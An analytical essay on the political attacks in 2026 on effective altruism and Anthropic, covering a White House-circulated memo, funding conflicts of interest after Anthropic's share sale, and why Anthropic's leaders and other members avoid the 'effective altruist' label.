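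The administration did not consistently oppose AI safety. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their new models before release, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compared the new arrangement to the Biden administration's. It was hard for officials to argue that testing models was un-American while they were arranging to do it themselves, so it was easier to attack the people who had asked for it first.

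### The memo about shrimp

Later in September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The news agency AFP, in an article carried by eNCA, called it "a White House memo". Axios's account is more specific and its reporters had the document, so the memo is better evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to think than of government policy.

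The memo accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and "possible machine minds over Americans". Each phrase distorts something that at least some effective altruists believe.

Effective altruists think foreigners and citizens matter equally, not that foreigners matter more. They send most of their anti-poverty money abroad because it goes further there. If saving a child's life took $5,500 in Ohio and $1 million in the Congo, they would send the money to Ohio by the same reasoning. A voter who thinks her own country should come first still disagrees with them, and the memo could have described that disagreement accurately.

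Some effective altruists argue that shrimp can suffer and that donors can spare very large numbers of them from suffering for very little money. Suppose someone thinks a shrimp's pain matters a ten-thousandth as much as a child's equally bad pain. If she adds pains together, she has to prefer sparing 20,000 shrimp that pain to sparing one child. Many people, including some effective altruists, find that conclusion absurd. But she still gives a child far more weight than a shrimp, and she isn't proposing to take anything from anyone's family. In the movement's 2024 survey, members on average wanted less than a quarter of its resources to go to all animals combined.

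The charge about future people is the closest to the truth. Longtermists argue that future people can matter more in total than people alive today, and Coefficient Giving spent more on long-term risks than on global health in 2025. But the charge is false of the movement as a whole, since members would split its resources almost evenly between longtermist causes and helping people in the near term. Many people who worry about AI are also thinking of people alive today.

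Some researchers think AI systems might one day have experiences, and ask how people should treat them if they do. Putting machines ahead of Americans would be a much more extreme position. It would also fit poorly with the same memo's claim that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", because most of the money in that pipeline funds work to keep AI under human control.

Donors linked to the movement did fund a pipeline of fellowships, think tanks and training programmes when hardly anyone else would, and they gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But they can't take credit or blame for everyone who now worries about AI, because AI agents that break into other companies' computers are alarming regardless of who paid for the research.

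The memo is least accurate about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom it places at the movement's founding. He had friends in the movement early on and once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, but Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld, Ord and MacAskill founded the organisations that started it. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, say they are not effective altruists. What the memo calls "the Anthropic knot" does include a real tie, since Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

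Other items in the memo seem meant mainly to provoke conservatives. It brings up veganism and abortion, though effective altruism has no doctrine about abortion, and it mentions Bankman-Fried without connecting him to the rest. It also portrays the movement as cultish. Critics could point to some of the shared houses in San Francisco, but the movement can't say who belongs to it or expel anyone, which would be unusual for a cult.

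A second document followed within days. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, reported that Amodei's opponents were circulating a brief, of unclear origin, that said he had "deep Democratic ties" and a record of attacking Trump. It was meant to reach the president before the two men had dinner. So at least some of the people attacking Anthropic that month seem to have cared more about Amodei's standing with Trump than about moral philosophy.

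### Too close to the companies

That autumn, other critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same ties. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. AI Frontiers, which published Williams's piece, also carries an essay by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy machines. Some people who work on AI safety therefore make a more careful version of the memo's charge about machine minds.

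In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's richest people embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Philanthropy has flattered rich men for centuries, and Bankman-Fried's case shows that effective altruism can too. But "hoarding" doesn't fit people who give most of their money away, so her argument depends on whether Silicon Valley's richest do.

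In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) focuses more on how the rich fool themselves. She observes that utilitarians can often convince themselves that what suits them is also good for everyone. She mentions a former Anthropic employee who recalled being asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the offer depended on his answer, but left before he received any shares.

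Effective altruists had raised a similar worry about themselves. In a discussion on their forum, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, one commenter relayed a complaint from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She said that many of the movement's institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose their influence inside the AI companies. The commenter thought Politico had a history of treating the movement unfairly, but called this dynamic unhealthy.

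Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the charge, that researchers such as Alstott were serving Anthropic's interests. In 2023 Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could entrench OpenAI and Anthropic by persuading Congress to require licences, because few other companies could get one. Levine replied that such rules would burden the biggest developers most. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also publicly opposed the licensing that these researchers were promoting, saying that it "looks like picking winners".

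### From Anthropic shares to advice on AI laws

The conflict of interest has grown much larger since then. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The money could affect advice about AI laws in the following way:

1. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other staff have promised shares worth billions of dollars.
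2. Most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, so some of the money will probably go to organisations that work on AI safety.
3. Some of those organisations advise governments on AI laws, or train people who do.
4. A strict law, such as a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, would probably lower Anthropic's share price.
5. An organisation that recommends the law is therefore recommending a cut in its own future income.

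Suppose a think tank in Washington owns no Anthropic shares but expects a tenth of the $100 million in shares that one Anthropic employee has pledged. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and then slipped towards $1 trillion. If the pledge was valued at the first-day price, the think tank's $10 million would shrink to about $5.7 million at a company value of $1 trillion. A loss of about $4.3 million is enough to put many researchers out of work, and a harsh new law could have the same effect.

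This can matter even if nobody is corrupt. The director might never think about the share price while she writes, but she knows which donors are likely to call her next report reckless. Donors acting in good faith might also support the organisations whose judgement they trust, and these will often share their view of Anthropic. After ten years, the friendly organisations would be much larger than the hostile ones. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because a think tank that softens a recommendation leaves no record of the stronger one.

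The usual defence is that the donors do not profit. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, promised in 2023 to put any returns into his philanthropy, and Levine called the idea that the funder or its grantees were after money "misguided". That answers the charge of greed, but a conflict of interest remains because the people who will receive the returns have an interest in Anthropic's success.

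Some people have had a stake in both sides without owning anything. Jason Matheny ran RAND while it took Open Philanthropy's money, joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and urged Congress to consider AI licensing. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* adds that he once sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee", and he may have been right about licensing. But a senator who heard from RAND, a Horizon fellow and Anthropic could easily have mistaken their opinions for independent ones.

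Some changes could weaken the link, though they wouldn't remove the gratitude or the friendships. Donors could sell their Anthropic shares soon after they are allowed to, since cash doesn't lose value when the share price falls. Advisory groups could publish how much of their income comes from employees of AI companies, and spread their funding so that losing one donor wouldn't ruin them.

### The statement against Anthropic

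The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety promises, and of lobbying for rules that suit its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

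This statement attacked Anthropic, which is very hard to square with the memo's implication that effective altruists, AI safety campaigners and Anthropic form a single bloc. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has warned about AI for two decades, signed the statement, as did Emerson Spartz, a founder of Nonlinear, and Elmore and the heads of other groups that want a pause. Sacks would call these people doomers, and his allies treat Anthropic as the center of the doomer movement.

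They weren't a unified group either. Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL to attack most of these movements, signed the same sentences as Soares. So did Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) noticed the same mixture in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Verdon and Soares presumably agree about almost nothing else, and Verdon may dislike Anthropic's warnings more than its recklessness.

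The split also shows in protests and public criticism of Anthropic. More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the sale, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants to make AI companies compete on safety and remains true to its original vision.

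The statement is less reassuring about conflicts of interest. None of the signatories named on the website lists an affiliation with Coefficient Giving or CEA. Their staff may disagree with the statement or avoid such public campaigns, so their absence proves little. But the Center for AI Safety seems to depend less on the movement's main donor than it used to. Amy Kremer, who leads a campaign group that grew out of one of the Center's projects, said in May 2026 that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years. If she is right, the organisation that led the attack had less to lose by it, as one would expect from Elmore's complaint.

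### Who paid, and who is only connected

Suspicion of Kremer's own group, Humans First, shows how a fair question about funding can turn into guilt by association. Kremer is a Trump ally who helped organise the rally beside the White House on 6 January 2021. Her group published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters asked the president to have the most powerful AI models examined before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Open Philanthropy had paid for the group's early work, which led some of Trump's other allies to suspect that effective altruists had created it to sell regulation to conservatives.

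They were entitled to ask who had paid to start the group. Kremer replied that it had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know him. She says she joined because chatbots had manipulated children and encouraged suicides. Even if Moskovitz had paid for everything, his motives would not make those stories false. Steve Bannon also signed the letter, and an old grant would not make him an effective altruist.

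The same article repeats an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that the movement spent $5.9 billion over six years on politics, lobbying and grants. That is nearly $1 billion a year, or about what Coefficient Giving spent on all its causes in 2025, including malaria. The estimate combines political donations with charitable grants of every kind, so it can't show how much anyone paid to influence AI laws.

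Headlines exaggerated the connections further. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, presented an investor as a godfather. Bankman-Fried did buy a large stake in Anthropic, which is a good reason to ask where the money came from, but not to think that Anthropic's warnings are fraudulent. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, raised the more useful question of who funds these groups, since their claim to be independent gives people a reason to check.

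The fair complaint is that so few people decide who gets funded. When one married couple's foundation pays for the think tank, the fellows and many of the researchers who testify, lawmakers hear less disagreement than they think they do, even if every expert is honest. Effective altruists would probably make the same complaint about an oil company that funded most of the experts on climate policy. Industry's larger budgets do not excuse effective altruists, but they make it strange for Sacks to complain about big money in AI politics. According to Hoodline, he backs the group that planned to spend $100 million on the midterms.

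Better disclosure would help. Any fellow in Congress could be listed with the name of the original donor, whether Moskovitz or Microsoft, and offices could keep fellows away from bills that affect the donor's investments. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* proposes that Congress develop its own experts so that it relies less on fellows and company briefings. Zwetsloot also told Politico in 2023 that he hoped for a day when programmes like his were "no longer necessary".

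## Why Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists

According to the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026, Dario Amodei helped to build effective altruism. He and his sister Daniela say they are not effective altruists. They have made only a few short statements on the subject, which can be compared with the long public record of what they, their colleagues and their company have done.

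### What they said

In July 2023, eight months after FTX collapsed, Dario Amodei told a *New York Times* podcast that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) treats this as a reluctant admission, but his answer was more forthcoming than the one his sister gave *Wired* in March 2025. She said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't "identify with that terminology", and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

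*Wired* also spoke to Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps write the principles that guide its AI model, Claude. She said she had "definitely" met effective altruists at the company, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Daniela Amodei later gave *Time* a different answer, comparing herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. Curi and Caputo report that her brother has insisted in press interviews, including one with *Vanity Fair*, that he is not a member of the movement. Effective altruism has no members, so this does not distinguish him from anyone else, including MacAskill.

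### Early pledges and donations

*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a pseudonymous EA Forum post from 30 March 2025 (burner2, 2025), responds to the *Wired* article by listing ties between the company and the movement. Other sources confirm many of these ties, though some are less significant than they seem.

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, according to the list, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei therefore signed in the pledge's first year, before anyone had settled on the name "effective altruism". One reader replied that this was more than ten years ago, and that the 46th signatory had since decided the movement was too stupid for him. The pledges are good evidence of what Amodei and Askell thought about giving at the time, but not of what they would call themselves now.

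Amodei's interest in GiveWell goes back even further. His sister said on a podcast that he was "a very early GiveWell fan", in 2007 or 2008, and *The New York Times* has traced his involvement to 2008, the year after GiveWell began. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for its blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked to prevent tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group at first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Shultz reports that he later changed his mind.

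That weighting can change which charity a donor chooses. Suppose $10,000 would save either two adults from tuberculosis or five infants through vaccines. A donor who thinks an adult's death is three times as bad as an infant's would count the two adults as six infants and choose the tuberculosis charity. One who thinks it is twice as bad would count them as four and choose the vaccines. Anyone choosing between the two charities has to compare the lives somehow, though Shultz finds it "unbecoming" to put numbers on them in this way. Amodei published his comparison so that readers could argue with it, and in making it he was plainly doing what MacAskill's definition describes.

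In a public discussion in April 2025, Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, recalled sharing a car to an event with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. On the way, they talked about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes his remarks, which came the month after Daniela Amodei called effective altruism an outdated term.

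According to the same list, Dario Amodei was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, another of its advisers. He probably did this advisory work more recently than the reader's "ten years" suggests, because Open Philanthropy had barely begun funding work on existential risk by early 2015.

### Investors, staff and trustees

Three of the movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. Big Technology reports that Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million of FTX's money for 13.56% of the company, valuing it at roughly $3.7 billion. It adds that several other effective altruists invested early on, "when the movement and company were close".

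Amodei says he saw enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off Anthropic's board and give him nonvoting shares. He said this after the fraud came out, but the terms of the investment are consistent with his account. He seems to have been more careful with Bankman-Fried than the movement's leaders were. Moskovitz and his wife moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to their spokesperson.

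Nolan reports that many early employees came from effective altruism. In January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Daniela Amodei's husband, to work on its safety strategy. The company didn't announce the appointment, which Fortune (2025) reported in February after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. He had worked there for two months when Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in March that she was no expert on effective altruism. Although a former marriage is weak evidence of anyone's opinions, both *Wired* and *Time* also mention that Askell used to be married to MacAskill.

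Askell's remark was more accurate about the staff as a whole. Anthropic started with 15 to 20 people. By November 2026 it had about 5,300 employees, more than the lower estimate of the size of the effective altruism community in 2019. Most of these employees almost certainly don't belong to the movement. One employee in the forum discussion, who identifies as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too. This employee thought the company had far more of the movement's flavour than almost any other large firm, but far less than the movement's own organisations.

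The trustees are a stronger tie than the staff. Anthropic set up a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares but can appoint a majority of the company's directors. In March 2025, the list says, its members were:

- Zach Robinson, the chief executive of CEA;
- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell;
- Kanika Bahl, who runs Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has supported for many years.

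A reader objected that Bahl had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed, and that taking the movement's money doesn't make her part of it. The objection is fair, as it would be for Inês, the hypothetical malaria researcher. But it doesn't apply to Robinson, who was running CEA while he had a say in who would govern Anthropic.

The trust has since become less distinctive. Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

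Two other items on the list are weaker evidence. Anthropic has hired someone to lead its work on whether AI models have welfare, a question that few people outside the movement discuss. Its first stated value is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is close to the language of longtermism, even if nobody borrowed it. Effective altruists aren't the only people who want to help others, as one reader replied, but most companies that say they want to help people don't promise to maximise anything, and few mention the long run.

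### The promise to give away 80%

All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledges at $79.4 billion using the last private share price. At the IPO price in November 2026, they were worth $112 billion. By the end of that month, the company's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion to about $1 trillion. If the shares fell in proportion, the pledges were then worth around $75 billion. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, and its predecessor have directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, about a ninth of even the lowest of these figures.

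Shultz cites Anthropic's encouragement of charitable giving as evidence that the Amodeis are "full of it" when they distance themselves from effective altruism. The company asks new employees to consider committing part of their shares to charity, and it matches their gifts with its own shares. It has also promised 5% of its shares to a separate public benefit fund.

All this is unusually generous, but it is effective altruism only if the founders compare causes before choosing where to give, and they haven't said how they will choose. Anthropic's filing for its share sale describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify the recipients or timing. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei explained the pledge with an argument that doesn't depend on effective altruism and that a social democrat could also make: AI could concentrate wealth to a degree "that will break society",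 and the people it made rich had a responsibility to respond.

One early gift also fits the movement badly. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The donor may have good reasons or political reasons, but it would be hard to show that savings for American children do more good per dollar than malaria nets. However, some employees have reportedly said that they will give to organisations linked to effective altruism, and Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to do something about extreme poverty. The money could tie Anthropic to the movement more closely than ever, but most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027.

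### Three claims in one denial

Someone at Anthropic who tells a reporter that she isn't an effective altruist could be making any of three claims:

- she doesn't use the name for herself;
- she doesn't belong to the community;
- her company has no important tie to the movement.

Nothing on record suggests that the Amodeis use the name. *Time* reports that they have never publicly embraced it, and people are entitled to decide what they call themselves. Daniela Amodei's remark that the term is outdated is harder to accept, since CEA was holding conferences under that name when she said it. One defender on the forum took her to mean that effective altruism was a very different idea and community when she first knew it, which would be a reasonable view but isn't what she said.

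It is less clear whether the Amodeis belong to the community. Dario Amodei certainly did in the early years, judging by what he did and who his friends were, but there is much less public evidence about what he does now. Daniela Amodei's husband is one of the best-known people in the movement, but that doesn't make her a member. One reader made the same point about her telling *Wired* that she was not "the expert" on effective altruism. Another replied that it was hard to see the remark as anything other than a lie. The remark is literally true, because hardly anyone is *the* expert and her husband has a better claim than she does, but it is evasive, because she could have told *Wired* more about effective altruism than almost any other executive in Silicon Valley.

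Anthropic has had important ties to effective altruism. The movement's donors helped fund the company, and the company's trustees included the head of CEA. Nobody at Anthropic said outright that it had no important tie to the movement, but burner2 argued that a reader who knew nothing else would take Askell's words to describe somewhere like Google, where you might happen to meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

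### The argument on the EA Forum

The post was popular, with a score of 319. burner2 accepted that the Amodeis needn't call themselves effective altruists, and objected only to the suggestion that the ties to the movement were weak. burner2 thought they could have said that many people at Anthropic are motivated by its principles. They had instead, in burner2's view, been evasive about something easy to check, and burner2 therefore trusted them less to be honest when more was at stake.

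Another reader complained that Anthropic had benefited from the years effective altruists spent raising money and training people, without acknowledging it. If everyone who benefits keeps quiet, outsiders never learn that the movement produces anything useful, and fewer of them support it. Each person who keeps quiet avoids some embarrassment, but the damage to the movement's name falls on everyone else who uses it.

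A third reader answered that Anthropic had given plenty back. Its early investors had made a great deal of money on paper, its founders had promised to donate most of theirs, and its researchers had published a lot of work on AI safety. The reader also argued that hiring people from the movement wasn't the same as taking them from it, if they thought the job was the best way to do good. The critic accepted much of this, but still thought people undervalued what the movement had provided, partly because companies like Anthropic didn't mention it. That narrower complaint holds up, because a company can give back far more than it received and still mislead people about whether it received anything.

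Some readers defended Daniela Amodei and Askell by saying that *Wired* had selected the quotations. The passage quoted only 44 words from the two women, and the article itself mentioned the investors from the movement. The Anthropic employee in the discussion thought the quotations gave a misleading picture of the company when read alone, and wouldn't have said them, but added that it is hard to look good when a journalist is searching your public statements for the most damaging ones. burner2 replied that the journalist had brought up the investors to show the connection, so their appearance in the article didn't make Anthropic any more candid. *Wired* may well have left out something franker that one of the women said, but either of them could have published it afterwards.

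One reader, who thought Anthropic should be less evasive, also noted that many of its fiercest opponents are effective altruists, so the movement had not simply benefited the company. The protests and the open letter of November 2026 have since made this more obvious. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's staff would still be sorry if 80,000 Hours started advising people not to work there. Both readers can be right, because the movement supplies the company with recruits and critics, including some people who have been both.

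The best defence of the Amodeis was an analogy to a Catholic who founds a company with money from Catholic investors, hires some Catholic staff, and ten years later has lost his faith. He can honestly say that he isn't a Catholic and that his firm isn't a Catholic company, and nobody should treat his gifts to charity as proof that he secretly still believes.

The analogy works for the name and the community but less well for the company, because this founder would also have let something like a bishop help choose his directors. An honest man would probably also mention that he used to be a Catholic if a reporter asked about his religion. Another commenter argued that honesty likewise requires people who have left effective altruism to acknowledge that they once belonged, and that they should ideally explain what changed.

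Readers also disagreed about how much this revealed about the leaders' characters. One was surprised that others hadn't expected it, since Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion and, he said, nearly all executives of companies that size talk this way. He compared effective altruists' ideals to a flu vaccine, which helps but leaves you needing other precautions. He thought effective altruists had instead treated their ideals like a measles vaccine, which works so well that parents can forget about measles. He said they should already have learned this from FTX.

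Another reader thought the remarks mattered more than that, because anyone fit to handle great power should find it easy not to distort the truth about a small matter. That goes too far, since many people who are vague about their old friends are scrupulous about their work. But the Amodeis had little to lose by being candid here, and they will face a much stronger temptation not to be if they ever have to report that one of their own models is dangerous.

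### Why they keep their distance

Nobody has published a document or testimony showing that Anthropic decided to play down its ties to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo state as a fact that the company has been working to distance itself from the movement, and burner2 inferred the same from the *Wired* quotations. The most likely reason is that Bankman-Fried, the most notorious effective altruist, had invested heavily in Anthropic. The company also sells its models mainly to businesses, which prefer conventional suppliers. Mowshowitz thought its filing for the share sale showed the same wish to sound as normal as possible, even while claiming a great mission.

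The political attacks can't have prompted the first denials, since Dario Amodei's podcast interview took place three years before the memo, but the attacks do give him and his sister a reason to continue.

Dario Amodei may also not think of his work as effective altruism. He told Big Technology that his father died in 2006 of a rare illness, and that within four years a new treatment had turned it from 50% fatal to 95% curable. His father's death led him to move from physics to biology, and he later moved to AI because biology seemed too complicated for people to understand unaided. He said he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. Someone with that history could agree with effective altruists about malaria and AI without believing he got either opinion from them.

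When the *Time* article appeared, readers on the forum noticed that Daniela Amodei's new comparison was warmer than her earlier answer to *Wired*. One thought it was the same position with better public relations. Another guessed that she couldn't repeat the earlier answer because people had laughed at it so much, but considered the new one more accurate, and the record supports that assessment of its accuracy. The vaguer answer doesn't seem to have protected the company, because the memo's author still found its ties to effective altruism.

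## Members who keep the commitments and drop the name

Many ordinary members of the effective altruism movement avoid its name, as Dario and Daniela Amodei do. Reporters ask the Amodeis whether they are effective altruists because Anthropic is worth about a trillion dollars, but hardly anyone asks ordinary members. Around the end of 2023, a year after the FTX bankruptcy, Rethink Priorities asked 398 members of the community what they had stopped doing. About 31% had stopped saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time, 6% had stopped promoting it for good, and under 3% had stopped donating.

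These figures probably make the movement look healthier than it was, because people who left in disgust are unlikely to fill in its surveys. If people who had permanently stopped promoting EA were only a fifth as likely to respond as everyone else, the 25 in the survey would represent 125 people in a full group of about 498. About a quarter of that group would then have stopped promoting EA, and about another quarter, 123 people, would have only dropped the name. Nobody knows the real response rates, so the survey can't show that dropping the name was five times as common as giving up on promoting EA.

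The survey gives some evidence that dropping the name isn't usually a first step towards leaving. Dropping the name was common at every level of satisfaction with the community, while most of the other withdrawals were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale. People who had dropped the name were slightly less likely to report most of the other withdrawals, though they were more likely to have paused their promotion of EA. A satisfied member might drop the name because she thinks it would hurt a project she wants to succeed.

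Rethink Priorities also asked why people were dissatisfied with the community, and 304 of the 398 gave reasons. The answers that people most often called very important were:

- how the movement ranks causes (22%);
- its leadership (20%);
- diversity and inclusion (19%);
- scandals (18%);
- too much attention to AI, existential risk and longtermism (16%).

Among the reasons for dissatisfaction, FTX alone came to 13%, the firing of Sam Altman to 4% and Wytham Abbey to less than 1%. FTX was the most cited of these scandals, but it wasn't most people's main complaint. These figures can't fully explain why people dropped the name, because some who did weren't dissatisfied.

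A larger survey in 2024 found that people still in the community rated their satisfaction with it at 7.11 out of 10 on average, close to the 7.16 recorded in 2022. About 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years. But when asked how comfortable they were telling other people about their involvement, only 53% chose one of the two most comfortable answers out of five.

### A reluctance older than FTX

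Some keen members avoided the name long before it became an embarrassment. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, written in October 2014, nine years before she voted to fire Altman, Helen Toner advised people not to call themselves effective altruists. She argued that feminism is an answer to the question of whether men and women should be equal, while effective altruism is itself a question, about how to do the most good with the resources available. In her view, supporting charities in poor countries was a best guess at the answer, and members should drop it if they found a better one.

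Toner also objected to the grammar. Someone who says "I am an environmentalist" tells you what she cares about, whereas someone who says "I am an effective altruist" seems to tell you that her altruism works. Toner thought "effective altruism" was already "a slightly impudent name", and that calling oneself an effective altruist was much worse. The label also led people to ask how much they had to donate to qualify, a question she didn't think worth trying to answer. She suggested "aspiring effective altruist" or "interested in Effective Altruism" instead.

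Other members had picked up a more general suspicion of labels from the programmer and investor Paul Graham. In his 2009 essay "Keep Your Identity Small", Graham argued that people can't think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity. "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you," he wrote. He made an exception for "scientist", because a scientist is committed only to following the evidence. If Toner was right that effective altruism is only a question, the same exception might apply to "effective altruist".

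In *Effective altruism is an ideology, not (just) a question*, Fodor (2019) defined an ideology as a set of beliefs that leads people to ask some questions and not others, use certain methods, and find certain answers plausible. A Marxist, for example, might ask which oppressive systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them. Asking how to do the most good already assumes that one can compare the value of very different causes, and that our historical ties to the people we might help don't much matter.

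Fodor tested the movement's openness by applying its argument for work on AI safety to religion. The original argument is that many experts think superhuman AI is possible, the results could be terrible, and few people work on preventing them, so the work has a very high expected value. Fodor pointed out that a sizeable minority of philosophers believe in God, that many religions threaten unbelievers with an eternity of suffering, and that few people systematically compare the evidence for different religions. By the same reasoning, that research should have a very high expected value. An effective altruist could answer that rival religions threaten opposite groups of people, so acting on the research might be no safer than ignoring it. Fodor complained that hardly anyone had bothered to answer. When he searched the EA Forum for "religion", he found a survey of members' demographics and one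 article about cooperating with religious organisations.

Toner had conceded part of this five years earlier. A reader told her that effective altruism also has a method, which includes treating everyone as roughly equally important and using evidence to persuade others. She replied that she would add this if she rewrote the essay, and that she had meant only to change how people felt about the movement, not to define it. Members quoted her title for years afterwards, but some newcomers weren't convinced. A self-described "EA-adjacent individual" wrote in *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* in December 2022 that after a year of close contact the movement still seemed more like an ideology.

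Fodor makes the stronger case about what the movement is, but that doesn't settle what anyone should call themselves. By his definition feminism is also an ideology, and many people happily call themselves feminists. Toner's point that the name sounds boastful still holds, because it depends only on the word "effective".

### The reasons people give now

The most common explanation is that the name covers too much. Isabel Dahlgren called herself EA-adjacent from high school, when she read Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. In *On my relation to effective altruism*, she explains that she accepts the movement's core ideas and has gained a great deal from its events, but mainly works on AI safety. She thinks it "more accurate" to say so than to use a name that also covers work on chickens and malaria. Other members have drifted away from the movement or feel that it has changed direction.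 One reader on the EA Forum wanted a word for people who were inspired by the "early" project but dislike its later direction, though the reader was reluctant to leave the existing name to those who support the change.

Dahlgren also thinks she isn't committed enough. She is a vegetarian, but she hasn't donated to GiveWell or taken the 10% pledge, and she calls this a failure to live up to her own standards. Toner had predicted this sort of worry. Because of it, a person who gives 8% of her income to malaria charities might decline the name out of modesty, while someone who has given nothing but writes long posts about AI uses it freely.

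A pseudonymous member called conflictaverse, low-key but enthusiastic since 2012, gave up the name because of the people in charge. conflictaverse had become upset about what the blogger Scott Alexander seemed to believe about race. Alexander held no position in the movement, so conflictaverse took the matter to CEA's Community Health team and other prominent members. Their answers were so weak that conflictaverse decided the leadership was "massively not walking the walk". Another reader replied that conflictaverse had Alexander's views wrong, in which case CEA had been right to do nothing. conflictaverse answered that feeling betrayed explains why someone leaves, even if the feeling rests on a mistake. That is true, but the leaders need to change only if they behaved badly; otherwise they need only explain themselves better.

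conflictaverse also compared effective altruism to Christianity. A liberal Episcopalian talking to someone who has only ever met Mormons may not want to say "I'm a Christian", because the listener will picture the wrong thing and there may be no time to explain. A newcomer who became interested in the movement well after FTX collapsed had the same difficulty with strangers. He agreed with many of the movement's principles, but expected anyone who heard the name to assume that he "reads a lot of blog posts and probably works in tech or finance". Since he would be trying to tell them how he chooses charities, he thought the name would communicate badly.

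Some people worry about how the label affects their thinking, and others about how it affects their audience. Dahlgren wants to hold her opinions lightly and fears that calling herself an EA "might make me less open-minded", though she adds that people in the movement take criticism well. Another member thought the main concern was being taken for a partisan, and gave the example of predicting that the New York Yankees will win the World Series, which people discount once they learn you are a fan. The analogy explains why someone would drop the name, but it is a poor defence of doing so. Listeners discount the prediction because a fan's judgement is less reliable, so a fan who hides her allegiance is withholding something they would want to know.

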